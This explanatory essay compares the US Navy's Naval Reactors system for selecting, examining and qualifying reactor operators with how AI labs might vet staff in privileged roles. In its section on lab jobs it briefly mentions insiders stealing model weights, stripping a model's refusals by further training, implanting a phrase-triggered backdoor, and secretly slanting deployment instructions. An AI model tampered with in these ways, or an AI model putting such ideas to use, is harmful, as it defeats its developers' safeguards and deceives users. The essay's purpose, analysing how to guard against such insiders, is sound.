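# Selecting, qualifying and drilling staff for privileged roles at AI labs: what the nuclear Navy's system offers

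## What is Naval Reactors, and which AI lab jobs are compared with its operators?

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for all of the Navy's nuclear reactors and the people who run them. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, under one director. The office helps decide who may supervise and operate its reactors, gives them about a year of schooling, examines them before they may work a shift alone, and keeps drilling and re-examining them for as long as they serve.

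AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, also have some employees whose errors or dishonesty could do harm well outside the company. Whether the labs should choose, examine and drill them in a similar way depends partly on how closely their jobs resemble a reactor crew's.

### How the office came about

In 1946 Congress put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of atomic energy. The Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few other officers and civilians to the Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors work. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official history (2025), Rickover came back to Washington and argued at every opportunity for a reactor that could drive a submarine. A reactor needs no air, whereas diesel submarines needed it for their engines and ran under water on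 batteries that lasted only hours.

On 4 August 1948 the Navy created a nuclear power branch with Rickover at its head. The Commission set up its own naval reactors branch in 1949 and, according to the Naval Submarine League, put Rickover in charge of that too. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in 1955.

Holding both posts gave Rickover unusual freedom. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role*, a critical retrospective, he fought the Commission as a Navy officer and the Navy as a Commission official, and relied on Congress to protect him from both. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) gives an example of that protection. In 1953 his fellow engineering officers passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate, which has to confirm military promotions,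 held up the whole list of new admirals until the secretary of the Navy ordered a special board, and the board promoted him.

Rickover ran the office for more than 33 years. He left on 31 January 1982, at age 82, when the last presidential waiver of his retirement age ran out (The New York Review of Books). Even Williams (2026), who heads the agency that now houses the Energy Department's half of the office, called him "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry" in an admiring tribute, *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

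The day after Rickover left, President Reagan formalized the arrangement with Executive Order 12344, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces. One person heads both halves. That person may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years unless the two departments agree otherwise. The order also made the director responsible for "assistance and concurrence in the selection, training, qualification, and assignment" of the people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors, so the Navy needs the director's agreement about who runs a reactor. Congress later wrote the order into law.

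Admiral William Houston has been the director since January 2024. In his budget testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), he wrote that he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, a practice that began with Rickover.

The office is small but oversees a large enterprise. At the end of 2024 the programme was operating 97 reactors, most of them aboard 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers, and had built up more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). Two laboratories with nearly 8,000 staff design and support the reactors, and six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build and repair the ships. Headquarters engineers in Washington make all the major technical decisions, including those on training.

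Since 1952 the programme has trained or enrolled more than 158,000 people (roughly 127,500 enlisted sailors, 28,000 officers and 2,400 civilians). About 3,000 operators train each year at the Navy's reactor site in Charleston, according to a briefing from the South Carolina Department of Commerce. The programme reports no reactor accident in its history, but it is harder to say how much of that record is due to its training.

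### What a reactor crew does

A naval reactor heats water by splitting uranium atoms. Pumps push the water round a sealed loop under enough pressure to stop it boiling. That water passes its heat to a second, separate loop, where the water does boil, and the steam drives the turbines that turn the propellers and make the ship's electricity. The crew keeps all this running while the ship changes speed, and it does its own maintenance and much of its own repair because there are no scientists or design engineers on board.

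The U.S. Navy's occupational standard *Electronics Technician, Nuclear Power (ETN)* (2026) lists the tasks of the sailors who handle reactor controls. Junior operators start up and shut down the reactor, work the throttles of the main engines, set the valves and switches for each system, and watch readings for trends. They also clean and test the instruments, replace faulty parts and survey compartments for radiation. For most of the plant's systems, the standard covers startup, shutdown, normal running and operation during a "casualty", the Navy's word for an equipment failure or accident. More senior sailors supervise the people on shift, audit the division's work and decide what tests a repaired system must pass. Junior sailors prepare and complete the checklists of valve positions, and sailors one grade above check them.

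Two features of the operator's job matter for any comparison. First, the reactors are small, stable by design, and able to adjust to ordinary changes in power without anyone acting at once, so the operator is one safeguard among several. Second, the crew lives a short walk from the reactor and depends on it for air, water and heat. A sailor who does the job badly is in danger along with everyone else aboard, which is not true of an employee at an AI lab who mishandles a model.

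### Three jobs at an AI lab

An AI model that answers questions and writes software is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights slightly. The final weights hold what the model has learned, and they can be stored as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model, and can usually remove the refusals its developer built in with a little further training.

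A deployment is a model in use. The developer loads the weights onto servers and adds software that gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, filters requests and answers, and controls who may use the model and which tools it may operate. The same weights can behave quite differently when these settings change. A deployment may serve the public, a few customers or only the lab's own staff.

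A release decision is a judgement about whether a particular model may go to certain people under certain safeguards. Lab staff normally test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour first, and somebody has to review the results and approve or refuse the release.

Each of these creates a privileged role, a job that puts its holder in a position to do unusual damage.

The first is the person with access to the weights. This might be an engineer who runs the storage systems, a researcher who loads saved copies for experiments, or an administrator who grants access to both. Such a person could carelessly copy the weights to a storage account that is open to the internet, or deliberately sell them or give them to a foreign intelligence service. Either way, the developer could not delete the copies other people hold or see what they do with them. Some of these staff can also alter the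 weights. One of them could train in a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears, and colleagues would have trouble finding it because nobody can yet determine a model's full behaviour by inspecting its weights.

A reactor operator's work has no exact equivalent to this, because a sailor can damage a reactor but cannot take a working copy of one off the ship.

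The person who changes or runs a live deployment is much closer to a watchstander, the Navy's term for someone on shift who operates or supervises part of the plant. Both look after a system while people depend on it, make routine changes under written procedures, and have to recognise trouble early. At a lab, one wrong setting could switch off a filter for every user at once or send out an untested version of the model. Someone acting in bad faith could give an accomplice unfiltered access, or secretly add a standing instruction that slants the model's answers on some subject. The engineers on duty can reverse the setting, often within minutes, but they cannot take back what the model has already told people or undo what it did with its tools in the meantime.

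The third job is approving a release, which may fall to an executive, a safety lead or one member of a committee. Mistakes in this job are errors of judgement, such as misreading a test result or failing to notice that nobody tested for the danger that mattered. An approver who knows that a model failed its tests but signs anyway because a competitor is about to launch has betrayed the trust that goes with the job, even if no spies are involved. The harm from a bad approval depends partly on the kind of release, because a lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download. This job looks less like an operator's than like that of the headquarters engineers, who never touch the controls but must approve any major change to the programme.

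So only one of the three jobs closely resembles operating a reactor. The comparison has to cover the whole naval system, including headquarters, to be useful for the other two.

### Competence, trustworthiness and authority

Arguments about who should hold such jobs often confuse competence, trustworthiness and authority. Competence is the knowledge and skill to do the job properly, including when something breaks. Trustworthiness concerns how a person will use that skill when unobserved, offered money or threatened. Authority is permission to act, which in practice means a login, a signature or a place on the duty roster. A person can have any one of these without the others.

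Suppose a storage engineer wrote the tool that moves model weights between data centres, then changed teams and lost the right to use it. Since then she has begun taking secret payments from a foreign company. She is still competent, and probably nobody at the lab knows the tool better, but she has no authority to use it and is no longer trustworthy. Examining her again would only confirm her competence. The lab is protected because it removed her access when she moved, and it would be safer still if somebody looked into her outside ties.

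Suppose a deployment team hires a graduate with a spotless record who reports his own errors before anyone else spots them. He is trustworthy, but he has never rolled back a failing model and is not yet on the roster. A thorough background check would rightly pass him, but it would not show how he would cope alone at three in the morning with an unfamiliar fault.

At the release stage the gap tends to run the other way. A vice-president may hold the right to approve a launch simply because it came with the post. If he cannot interpret the test results and has an undisclosed stake in the product's biggest customer, he has the authority but neither the competence nor the impartiality to use it well. Training his staff and vetting his engineers would not fix this, because the company never required him to qualify for that authority.

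These categories overlap somewhat. Admitting to a misread gauge takes honesty, but it is also part of running a plant well, so an instructor who watches someone do it learns a little about both trustworthiness and competence. Still, the nuclear Navy has long drawn the distinction. In a 1979 article for a government magazine, which *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* (Yang, 2025) reprints, Rickover called for an independent check on all work, including his own. He gave two reasons: "Even the most dedicated individual makes mistakes", and many people are less than fully dedicated. The first reason concerns competence and the second, more or less, trustworthiness. His rule on authority was that one identifiable person must be responsible for a job, because when a committee shares the responsibility, nobody has it.

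Rickover's career shows how a person can keep authority after the grounds for it have gone. Officers who were aboard at the time claimed that he endangered at least two submarines during sea trials with hasty orders, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the foreword to Duncan describes a man who took no account of his own failing powers. Both accounts come from people who were not neutral, and neither amounts to an investigation. But the Navy repeatedly examined its reactor operators, while Rickover kept his post for as long as Congress and successive presidents supported him. Reagan's order at least set the director's term at eight years.

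Under the same order, the director must help with and agree to selection, training, qualification and assignment. Training is clearly about competence, and assignment grants authority. The other two are harder to classify. Rickover's interviews might have tested intelligence, candour or nerve, and an examining board that passes a candidate both judges skill and opens the way to authority. Vetting, the check on a person's loyalties and outside ties, is not on the list. The order mentions security only in a separate clause, among the kinds of programme support that the director oversees. An AI lab that copied the naval system piece by piece could therefore end up with very capable staff and no better protection against theft. A lab needs to know which parts of the system address competence, which address trustworthiness and which address authority, and how well each works.

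## How did Rickover choose people, and does that kind of interview work?

Rickover interviewed every officer who entered the nuclear programme and every engineer who joined his headquarters, and nobody got in without his approval. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Steven Krahn called selection probably the most important part of the system, because no amount of teaching would make a badly chosen person fit to supervise a reactor. Krahn was not neutral, since he had been an engineer on the headquarters staff and was urging the rest of the Department of Energy to learn from its methods.

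John Crawford, Rickover's deputy manager from 1960 to 1963, gave a more detailed account in 1992 for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers. Crawford once asked Rickover when he had learned to choose people so carefully. Rickover said it began on a battleship, one Sunday when he was the duty officer and a large group of new sailors came aboard. He spent the afternoon reading their files and listing the most promising, and the next day he asked to have them in the engineering department. Nobody else had asked for these men, so he got them, and he believed they helped the department win the Navy's engineering award. He had chosen them entirely from paperwork, although his later system became famous for its interviews.

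### From the shortlist to Rickover's office

The Navy narrowed the field before candidates met Rickover. Officers who hoped to command ships normally had to be in the top half of their class at the Naval Academy, or have a comparable college record. Engineers for headquarters had to be in the top tenth. The Bureau of Naval Personnel, which assigned officers to jobs, discussed likely candidates with experienced submariners on Rickover's staff, who between them knew most submarine officers and could predict who had little chance. The bureau then ordered the chosen officers to Washington. By 1980 most candidates were students at the Naval Academy or in other college programmes who were about to become officers.

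Each candidate first saw three senior members of the headquarters staff, a mix of officers and civilians from different divisions, who had the candidate's grades and class standing. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes each. According to Duncan, Rickover made his engineers hold them in somebody else's office so that their own telephones would not interrupt.

The interviewers had no set questions and no formal criteria, so the interviews could vary a lot. They might ask a candidate to solve a calculus problem, explain a principle of thermodynamics or describe something from his course, then move on to world affairs or hobbies. *The Rickover Interview* is Harper's account of the day he spent at headquarters as a Naval Academy student in November 1974. His first interviewer had him derive equations and explain how entropy enters the second law of thermodynamics. The second asked how the machinery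 that moves a reactor's control rods works when "all vital loads are dropped", a question Harper did not understand. The third asked what Harper would like to know and, when Harper asked something about submarines, talked for 25 minutes.

Crawford's colleagues wanted to know why a candidate's grades were good, since high marks could come from hard work, a retentive memory or clear reasoning. They cared a great deal about reasoning, because a reactor crew may have to think through an emergency that no procedure covers. They took improving grades, or a job that helped pay for college, as signs of a hard worker. They asked serving officers about the equipment in their care, and the answers often showed how much technical interest an officer took in it. They also pressed candidates on whether they meant to stay in the Navy, because training places were scarce and civilian power companies were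 hiring. Krahn's list was similar, with intelligence, forcefulness and common sense at the top.

After each session, the interviewer wrote an assessment covering the questions he had asked and his recommendation. Rickover did not let the interviewers compare notes until they had all finished writing. Crawford collected the three assessments and sent them to Rickover.

Rickover then interviewed the candidate and made the decision alone. He often decided after one session, though he called a few people back three or four times, and when in doubt he might send the candidate to a senior colleague whose judgement he trusted. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told Congress that selection took account of academic ability, an honest desire to join the programme, and personal character "as demonstrated by any acts reflecting unreliability". An employer would look for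 such acts in a person's record at least as much as in an interview.

According to Crawford, Rickover approved most of the candidates on whom the preliminary interviewers had reached a favourable consensus, but Crawford gave no percentage. Duncan wrote that Rickover occasionally overruled his engineers, both to accept and to reject candidates. The closest figure is from 1957, when Rickover asked professors of naval science to recommend their best students for headquarters and took 19 or 20 out of about two dozen. Because these were engineers picked by their teachers, the figure is a weak guide to how he treated ships' officers. But if he usually agreed with his staff, most of the selection had happened before a candidate reached his office.

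Crawford gave one example of what Rickover's final interview could add. He and two colleagues had approved a young officer stationed at Newport, impressed by his dedication to the Navy. Rickover discovered that the man spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds, so he called in all three interviewers and told them off for missing it.

The interviews could also expose a misleading personnel file. The Navy once nominated a carrier air group commander to train as second-in-command of the nuclear carrier Enterprise. His commanding officers had consistently rated him outstanding, but all three interviewers found him dull and poorly qualified. Crawford, who had served as a deck officer on carriers, also learned that the man had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge, although the job involved ship handling. Rickover got the nomination withdrawn. Crawford then telephoned an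 officer who had written one of the glowing reports, who admitted that he had seen little of the man's work and had not thought much of it, but had not felt justified in spoiling a good record.

It is not clear how many people Rickover interviewed. The foreword to Duncan puts the interviews "in the thousands", while some popular accounts give totals in the tens of thousands. If the programme's roughly 28,000 officers since 1952 had joined at an even rate, about 11,500 would have joined in the 30 years before Rickover left. He probably interviewed more than that, because he was responsible for 153 reactors in 1979, far more than the programme runs now, and he also interviewed people he turned down. A total well above 10,000 is therefore plausible, but this is only a rough estimate.

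Rickover's successors, including Admiral Houston, kept up the interviews. The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Propulsion Training (Surface and Submarine)* (2019) describes how officers reach them. They apply in writing and must have passed a year of college calculus and a year of calculus-based physics. A board of officers screens their records, and the Navy orders those who look qualified to Washington for interviews with its nuclear propulsion office. Krahn wrote that the three preliminary interviews, mostly technical, had hardly changed since Rickover's day, and that the director still conducted the final interview and made the decision.

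### What the pressure was for

Rickover left most of the technical questions to his engineers. According to Duncan, he wanted to see whether a candidate could grasp an unexpected situation, think quickly and answer without evasion, because he believed running a reactor required all three. He might ask about a low grade, how many hours the candidate studied, or whether he was engaged and who had proposed. About half of the interviews were rough. The approved military reply to criticism, "No excuse, sir", infuriated Rickover because it explained nothing. A candidate would have done better to admit he had been lazy.

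Crawford described the purpose similarly. He said Rickover demanded complete candour and disliked answers designed to please him. A candidate with good enough qualifications could expect to get in if he stayed calm, listened to the questions and held on to his real convictions, even when the interview seemed to have gone badly. Crawford described a young officer whom the Navy had ordered to attend an interview. The officer told Rickover he would rather study in Switzerland, and Rickover dismissed him. A few days later the officer came back to say he had changed his mind, and Rickover told him it was too late and threw him out again. Two days after that, the officer learned he had been accepted. Crawford guessed that Rickover liked his independence.

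Bruce DeMars, who ran Naval Reactors from 1988 to 1996, described a similar experience from 1960 in an oral history excerpted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *DeMars, Bruce, Adm., USN*. Rickover asked why he had done worse at submarine school than at the Naval Academy. DeMars said he lived near a golf course and played too much golf, and Rickover threw him out after about 30 seconds. Two hours later a staff member gave him a mathematics book and a physics book and told him to come back in four months for an exam. He studied between watches on a diesel submarine, took the six-hour exam and saw Rickover again. This time Rickover tossed him a cigar and told him to smoke it and write a report. DeMars recommended better storage for the cigars, and the office accepted him a couple of hours later. The exam was much more relevant than the cigar report to whether he could pass nuclear power school.

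Blomquist, a nuclear engineer who had been through the interview, called it a stress test in his 2026 newspaper column *Nuclear Notes*. He thought it tested whether a future officer would resist superiors who wanted him to cut corners. The theory is appealing because an operator who gives in to an angry captain is dangerous. But it is one candidate's interpretation many years later, and Rickover was an odd person to play the bad superior, because candidates knew he was the man most committed to doing things properly.

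The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan had worked with Rickover since the 1940s and took a much darker view. He thought the interviews existed only to establish Rickover's dominance from the start, and cited as proof that nuclear engineering hardly ever came up. This is weak evidence, because three engineers had already asked the technical questions. His claim that the officers Rickover rejected were as capable as those he accepted is harder to dismiss. The rejected officers never ran a reactor, so nobody could compare the two groups.

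The interviews may not have tested candour as well as Rickover thought, because his methods became widely known. Duncan wrote that candidates already knew where the admiral would sit, roughly what he would ask, and that they should answer quickly and honestly. DeMars's preliminary interviewers had told him to tell the truth. By 1974 Harper knew that Rickover's staff had sawn down the front legs of the candidate's chair, so it did not bother him, and some of his classmates were recording which engineers took which candidates upstairs. When candidates know that frankness is rewarded, a frank answer may show only that they prepared.

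Crawford believed that Rickover could detect evasion, but Blomquist's interview is mixed evidence for this. When Rickover asked about a C in a college physics course, Blomquist admitted after several follow-up questions that he had not worked hard enough. Rickover also pressed him repeatedly about marriage, but Blomquist hid that he was about to propose to his girlfriend, and he passed. One case proves little, and the question was arguably none of Rickover's business. Still, candidates who misled Rickover had no reason to tell him, so he must have overestimated how often he caught people.

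### Complaints about the system

Other officers objected strongly. A submariner whom Rickover turned down could expect never to command a nuclear submarine, and as the fleet converted to nuclear power there were fewer and fewer other submarines to command. Critics thought this was too much power over other people's careers for any single officer, especially an engineering specialist who had never commanded a submarine himself. Stories of his rudeness strengthened the opposition, and some of the people he shouted at had not asked to be interviewed. In 1963, when the Navy was deciding whether to keep him past retirement age, his method of choosing officers was perhaps the most serious point in dispute, according to Duncan. The Navy reluctantly extended his term, partly because of pressure from Congress.

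Crawford accepted that these complaints were widespread and offered several replies. The first was that Rickover answered to the Atomic Energy Commission for the safety of the training reactors on land, and every nuclear officer had to train on one, so it was reasonable for him to decide who could touch them. This is a good argument for giving Rickover a veto, but a weaker one for allowing no appeal, since someone else could have reviewed his rejections without lowering the standard.

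Crawford also argued that the system resisted influence. He once interviewed the son of a senior Atomic Energy Commission official who ranked well above Rickover. The young man asked him not to mention it, and Crawford told Rickover only after Rickover had signed the approval. Rickover seemed slightly put out at first, but agreed that Crawford had followed his own rule. This was a fair test, though only one case, and it worked because Crawford hid the family connection from Rickover until he had made the decision.

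As complaints about his rudeness spread, Rickover began to have another officer in the room. Crawford said this was to guard against self-serving stories from people who failed, so the witness was there mainly to protect Rickover. Harper also had to sign a statement on his way out that nobody had belittled or hazed him. He didn't yet know whether he had got in, and few ambitious 21-year-olds would have refused.

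In reply to the suggestion that Rickover could have left the choice to his three interviewers, Crawford said he thought the final interview was valuable even when it changed nothing. It showed the whole organisation that Rickover cared more about people than anything else, and the interviewers knew that he was judging their work too. On days when several hundred Academy students came through, he might stay in the office past midnight, which showed staff that he didn't regard hiring as a chore for the personnel department. But this benefit comes from the boss's time and attention, and doesn't depend on his being a good judge of character or on the sawn-off chair.

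### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists test a hiring method by scoring candidates and comparing the scores with how well the same people later do the job, usually according to their supervisors. The result is a correlation called the validity coefficient. For practical purposes it runs from 0, where the scores have no relation to later performance, to 1, where they rank people in exactly the right order. No common method gets close to 1, because performance also depends on training, colleagues, health and luck.

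For years most textbooks relied on figures that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, and most of the estimates fell. The last column of the table converts the newer figures into something easier to picture. It gives the chance that, out of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher score will turn out to be better at the job. Tossing a coin would give 50%. (The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.)

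| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers against a written scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. A job-knowledge test examines what the candidate knows about the work, and a work sample has the candidate do part of it.

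The estimates fell because Sackett's team argued that earlier researchers had applied a statistical correction far too widely. An employer can only measure the performance of people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will all be fairly similar, and the link between score and performance will look weaker than it would among all the applicants. To correct for this, researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But many studies test existing staff whom the employer hired on other grounds. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores do, so a large correction inflates the result.

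In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that existing staff are often more alike than Sackett's team assumed, and that leaving out the correction therefore makes the methods look worse than they are. Sackett's team answered that researchers should make the correction only where they have trustworthy data on how alike the staff are. The dispute is unresolved and matters most for cognitive ability tests. It matters less for the choice between the two kinds of interview, because structured interviews come out well ahead in both the old and new figures. Results also differ a lot between workplaces. In the 2022 analysis, most of the validity figures for structured interviews fell between roughly 0.2 and 0.65, so a badly designed structured interview may be no better than an unstructured one.

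The naval interviews were closer to the unstructured kind. The format was the same for everyone, but the questions varied and nobody scored the answers on a common scale. Harper's third interviewer probably learned very little, because he spent 25 minutes talking. Rickover's own interview was even less structured. He asked whatever he liked and could overrule everyone else based on his impression.

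Some other features look much better, and the most useful was probably the rule against comparing notes. If interviewers talk first, the most senior or confident one tends to sway the others. If they write separately, their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ratings of any two interviewers correlate at 0.5. A standard formula then predicts that the average rating from three of them would correlate at 0.75 with the average from another three, so the result depends much less on which interviewers a candidate happens to get. The Navy got part of this benefit, but Rickover combined the three opinions in his head when he could have averaged them.

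Asking candidates to solve technical problems also has decent support, as does the exam DeMars took. For students, though, these tested general ability more than job knowledge, because most had never seen a reactor. The Navy had already removed people with poor grades, so the remaining candidates were academically quite similar, and another 20 minutes of calculus probably distinguished between them less well than the table implies. The Navy's year of training is a stronger test. It includes six months of operating a real reactor under supervision, which is in effect a very long work sample, and roughly a tenth of the people who pass the interviews fail the training.

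An AI lab has an easier task when it hires engineers who have already run large systems. It can test their job knowledge directly, or give them a broken test deployment and watch them repair it.

The stress tactics are harder to judge because the table doesn't cover them. One could defend them as a crude work sample, since an officer may have to contradict an angry superior, but then every candidate should face the same situation. An interviewer could play a captain who orders the candidate to skip a safety check because the ship is late, then score the reply against examples of good and bad answers written beforehand. That would test what Blomquist thought Rickover was testing, without Rickover's stress tactics.

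This research applies only partly to reactors. It mostly covers ordinary jobs and supervisors' ratings, and a method that predicts who will be a well-regarded employee may not predict who will cause a rare accident. The published accounts of Rickover's interviews are mainly memories from people he accepted, so no one can calculate a validity coefficient from them. A proper calculation would have required the Navy to keep the scores and admit some of the candidates he wanted to reject.

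### Why an interview cannot find a malicious insider

Validity figures describe how well a method ranks people on a trait that varies across the workforce, such as skill. But very few employees ever attempt theft or sabotage, which makes those few extremely hard to pick out.

Suppose some AI labs together have 10,000 staff, 5 of whom intend to steal model weights or sabotage a system. The labs screen everyone with an interview, a questionnaire or both. The screen catches 80% of the malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous for a method that relies on answers from people who may be lying.

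The screen flags 4 of the 5 malicious staff and about 500 of the 9,995 honest staff (5%). More than 99% of the roughly 504 people flagged are therefore innocent. The fifth malicious employee has passed and may now attract less suspicion than before.

The labs could investigate everyone on the list. At 20 hours each, that would take about 10,000 hours, or five investigators working full time for a year, and 500 innocent people would be under suspicion in the meantime. The labs could also put the 504 through a second screen of the same accuracy. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, it would leave about 28 people, on average 3 of them malicious. But a nervous or awkward employee who seems suspicious in one interview will probably seem suspicious in another, and someone who lied well the first time will probably do it again, so a second interview would help much less. For half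 of the people flagged by a single screen to be malicious, the screen would have to wrongly flag only about 1 honest person in 2,500.

The same screen would be quite useful for finding incompetence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 could not do the job, which is close to the failure rate in naval training, it would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 450 others. Nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would be unable to do the job. A lab could reasonably send all 1,250 for further testing, and the 450 wrongly flagged would lose an afternoon. The screen is equally accurate in both cases, and it is more useful here only because the problem is more common.

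Crawford's stories also roughly fit this pattern. The interviews caught an officer with the wrong experience and another who was less committed to the Navy than he seemed. Neither man was an enemy agent, and neither seems to have tried hard to hide anything. A trained spy would have prepared for the interview and, like Harper and his classmates, would have found out about the chair in advance. Background checks are somewhat better suited to detecting spies because they draw on financial records, former employers and other sources the candidate doesn't control, but they have the same base-rate problem if a lab treats every oddity as a sign of guilt.

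Interviews can also fail because people change after they are hired. The storage engineer in the earlier example was honest when the lab hired her and became corrupt only later, so even a perfect interview then would have found nothing wrong.

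## How does a naval nuclear operator qualify, and how is a qualification lost?

Passing the interviews only admits an officer to classroom training. To run a reactor plant unsupervised, she has to qualify: experienced people examine her, watch her work, and record that she can do a specific job on a specific ship. She has to qualify again for each bigger job. Since interviews miss a lot, these later stages also give the Navy several more chances to discover that it chose the wrong person.

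The table shows the main stages for an officer who joins straight from college and goes to a submarine.

| Stage | Timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks | School staff, though only the director of Naval Reactors can drop an officer |
| Prototype | 24 weeks | Training staff, with the same limit |
| Engineering officer of the watch | Roughly the first year aboard | The ship's captain |
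| Engineer's examination | After 16 to 20 months aboard | Naval Reactors headquarters |
| Course for future captains | Three months, usually more than ten years into a career | Naval Reactors headquarters |

### A year ashore

Nuclear Power School in Charleston teaches the theory. Officers take a graduate-level course that includes thermodynamics, electrical engineering and reactor dynamics, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. Enlisted sailors attend a technical school first, then take a version of the course at first-year college level.

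This is a lot of theory for people who will mostly follow written procedures. Krahn explained that submarines often operate alone and under radio silence, so the crew can't ask headquarters for help. If the plant goes outside its normal limits, the crew has to know how to bring it back and what damage it may have suffered. In combat, a captain may also need to know how far he can safely push the plant.

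The officer then moves to a prototype, on land in New York State or on one of the moored training ships in Charleston, which are retired submarines with working reactors. There she stands watches under an instructor, takes written and oral examinations, and responds to simulated emergencies. Officers train on every watch station, including those that enlisted sailors normally fill, because they will supervise the people who work there.

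Two moored ships trained more than 37,000 operators over 34 years, or about 1,100 a year, according to Joint Base Charleston's *Naval Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston Celebrates Major Program Milestones* (2024). A newer pair has replaced them, and the new course relies more on simulators, from desktop programs to full mock-ups. Every student must still qualify on a working reactor before joining a ship. Krahn wrote that Naval Reactors firmly believed in training on a real reactor, because only that would expose students to the behaviour and risks they would meet at sea.

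Krahn put the failure rate during this first year at roughly a tenth. His paper is undated, but he described the moored submarines as a recent development, so he probably wrote it in the 1990s. The figure combines officers and enlisted sailors and counts only academic failures, not departures for medical, disciplinary or personal reasons.

Officers failed less often than enlisted sailors, and Krahn gave most of the credit to the interviews. But officers also arrive with a college degree that includes calculus and physics, which would help them regardless of the interviews. The director must personally approve each officer's removal, so he sees every case in which his own selection went wrong.

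### The card, the watches and the board

Officers and enlisted sailors who qualified at the prototype have to requalify when they arrive at their ship, partly because the plants differ. The older pair of moored ships, for example, used a type of reactor that the Navy no longer has in any submarine at sea.

The officer's first goal is to become engineering officer of the watch, who supervises the whole reactor plant for a shift. She starts with a qualification card, which lists everything she must know or do before anyone will examine her. Someone who already holds the qualification must sign for each item.

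For the steam system, say, she would read the manual, trace the pipes through the engine room and find every valve. Then she would go to a qualified watchstander, who might ask her to draw the system from memory and explain what would happen if a particular valve stuck shut. If she couldn't, he would tell her what to study and she would come back another day. Other items on the card are practical, such as starting up the reactor or directing the response in a casualty drill.

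During these months she also stands watches under instruction. A qualified officer stays beside her, remains responsible for the plant, and can take over at any moment. She then takes a written exam and appears before the oral board.

A board usually has about three members who know the plant well, such as the ship's engineer, another qualified officer and a senior enlisted supervisor. They may start by asking the candidate something simple, like the steps for starting a pump, and then keep changing the situation: the pump stops, an alarm sounds, and a gauge reading conflicts with the alarm. They want to find the limit of her knowledge and see how she responds when she reaches it. Admitting that she doesn't know and saying where she would look is a much better answer than a confident guess. If she does badly, the board sends her to study and examines her again later. If she does well, it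 recommends her to the captain, who makes the final decision.

A pass qualifies an operator for one job on one ship. It doesn't mean she could run the engineering department or do the same job on another submarine. In practice, it means the captain is willing to sleep while she is in charge of the reactor.

Each part of this process can reveal something the others miss. The qualification card shows whether a candidate has covered everything, and the supervised watches show how she behaves when she is tired or bored. Every candidate answers the same questions in the written examination, and the board can follow up on a vague answer.

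However, all the examiners on a ship work with the candidate, and they have to cover her shifts until she qualifies. A crew short of watchstanders therefore has a reason to examine her leniently. Sailors use the word "gundecking" for signing off work that nobody did.

### The examinations at headquarters

The engineer's examination partly solves this problem because Naval Reactors headquarters runs it, and the examiners don't need the candidate on their watch rota. Every officer has to take the written and oral parts, even those who will never serve as a ship's engineer.

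Under the Navy's January 2025 instruction on nuclear personnel, an officer takes the examination after 16 to 20 months aboard. Including the year ashore, that is about two and a half years after she starts nuclear training, or somewhat later if she attends other schools in between.

An officer who fails for the first time can try again 3 to 9 months later. The minimum wait gives her time to study and prevents her from retaking the exam repeatedly until she passes by luck. If an unprepared candidate had a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, she would have a 67% chance of passing within five monthly attempts, but only a 36% chance with two attempts. The maximum wait stops her from putting off the second attempt indefinitely.

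Many years later, an officer chosen to command a nuclear ship returns to headquarters for a three-month course. Senior staff engineers teach the course, which covers reactor physics, metallurgy, welding, chemistry and radiological control, and set written and oral examinations harder than the engineer's examination. Krahn wrote that the captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer have to be the most technically qualified people aboard because they must make the right decision on the spot in an emergency. The director personally decides who passes the command course and the engineer's examination.

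Officers have a limited time to reach each level. According to Krahn, candidates who struggle get intensive help, but those who still can't qualify leave the programme permanently. Some people who do well in the early stages reach the limit of their ability and fail at the later ones. The rule is harsh, because it ends the nuclear career of someone who may have been good at her previous job.

### Engineers who approve but do not operate

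Krahn argued that headquarters engineers need to be as well qualified for their work as the crews are for theirs, because crews have to follow what the engineers approve. Naval Reactors trains the engineers separately.

During the first six months, a new engineer takes a course on naval reactor systems taught by senior staff, with homework and tests. After six to twelve months at headquarters, he goes to a reactor engineering school at the Bettis laboratory, one of the programme's two main laboratories, for a full graduate curriculum. Most of the teachers are working engineers from the laboratory.

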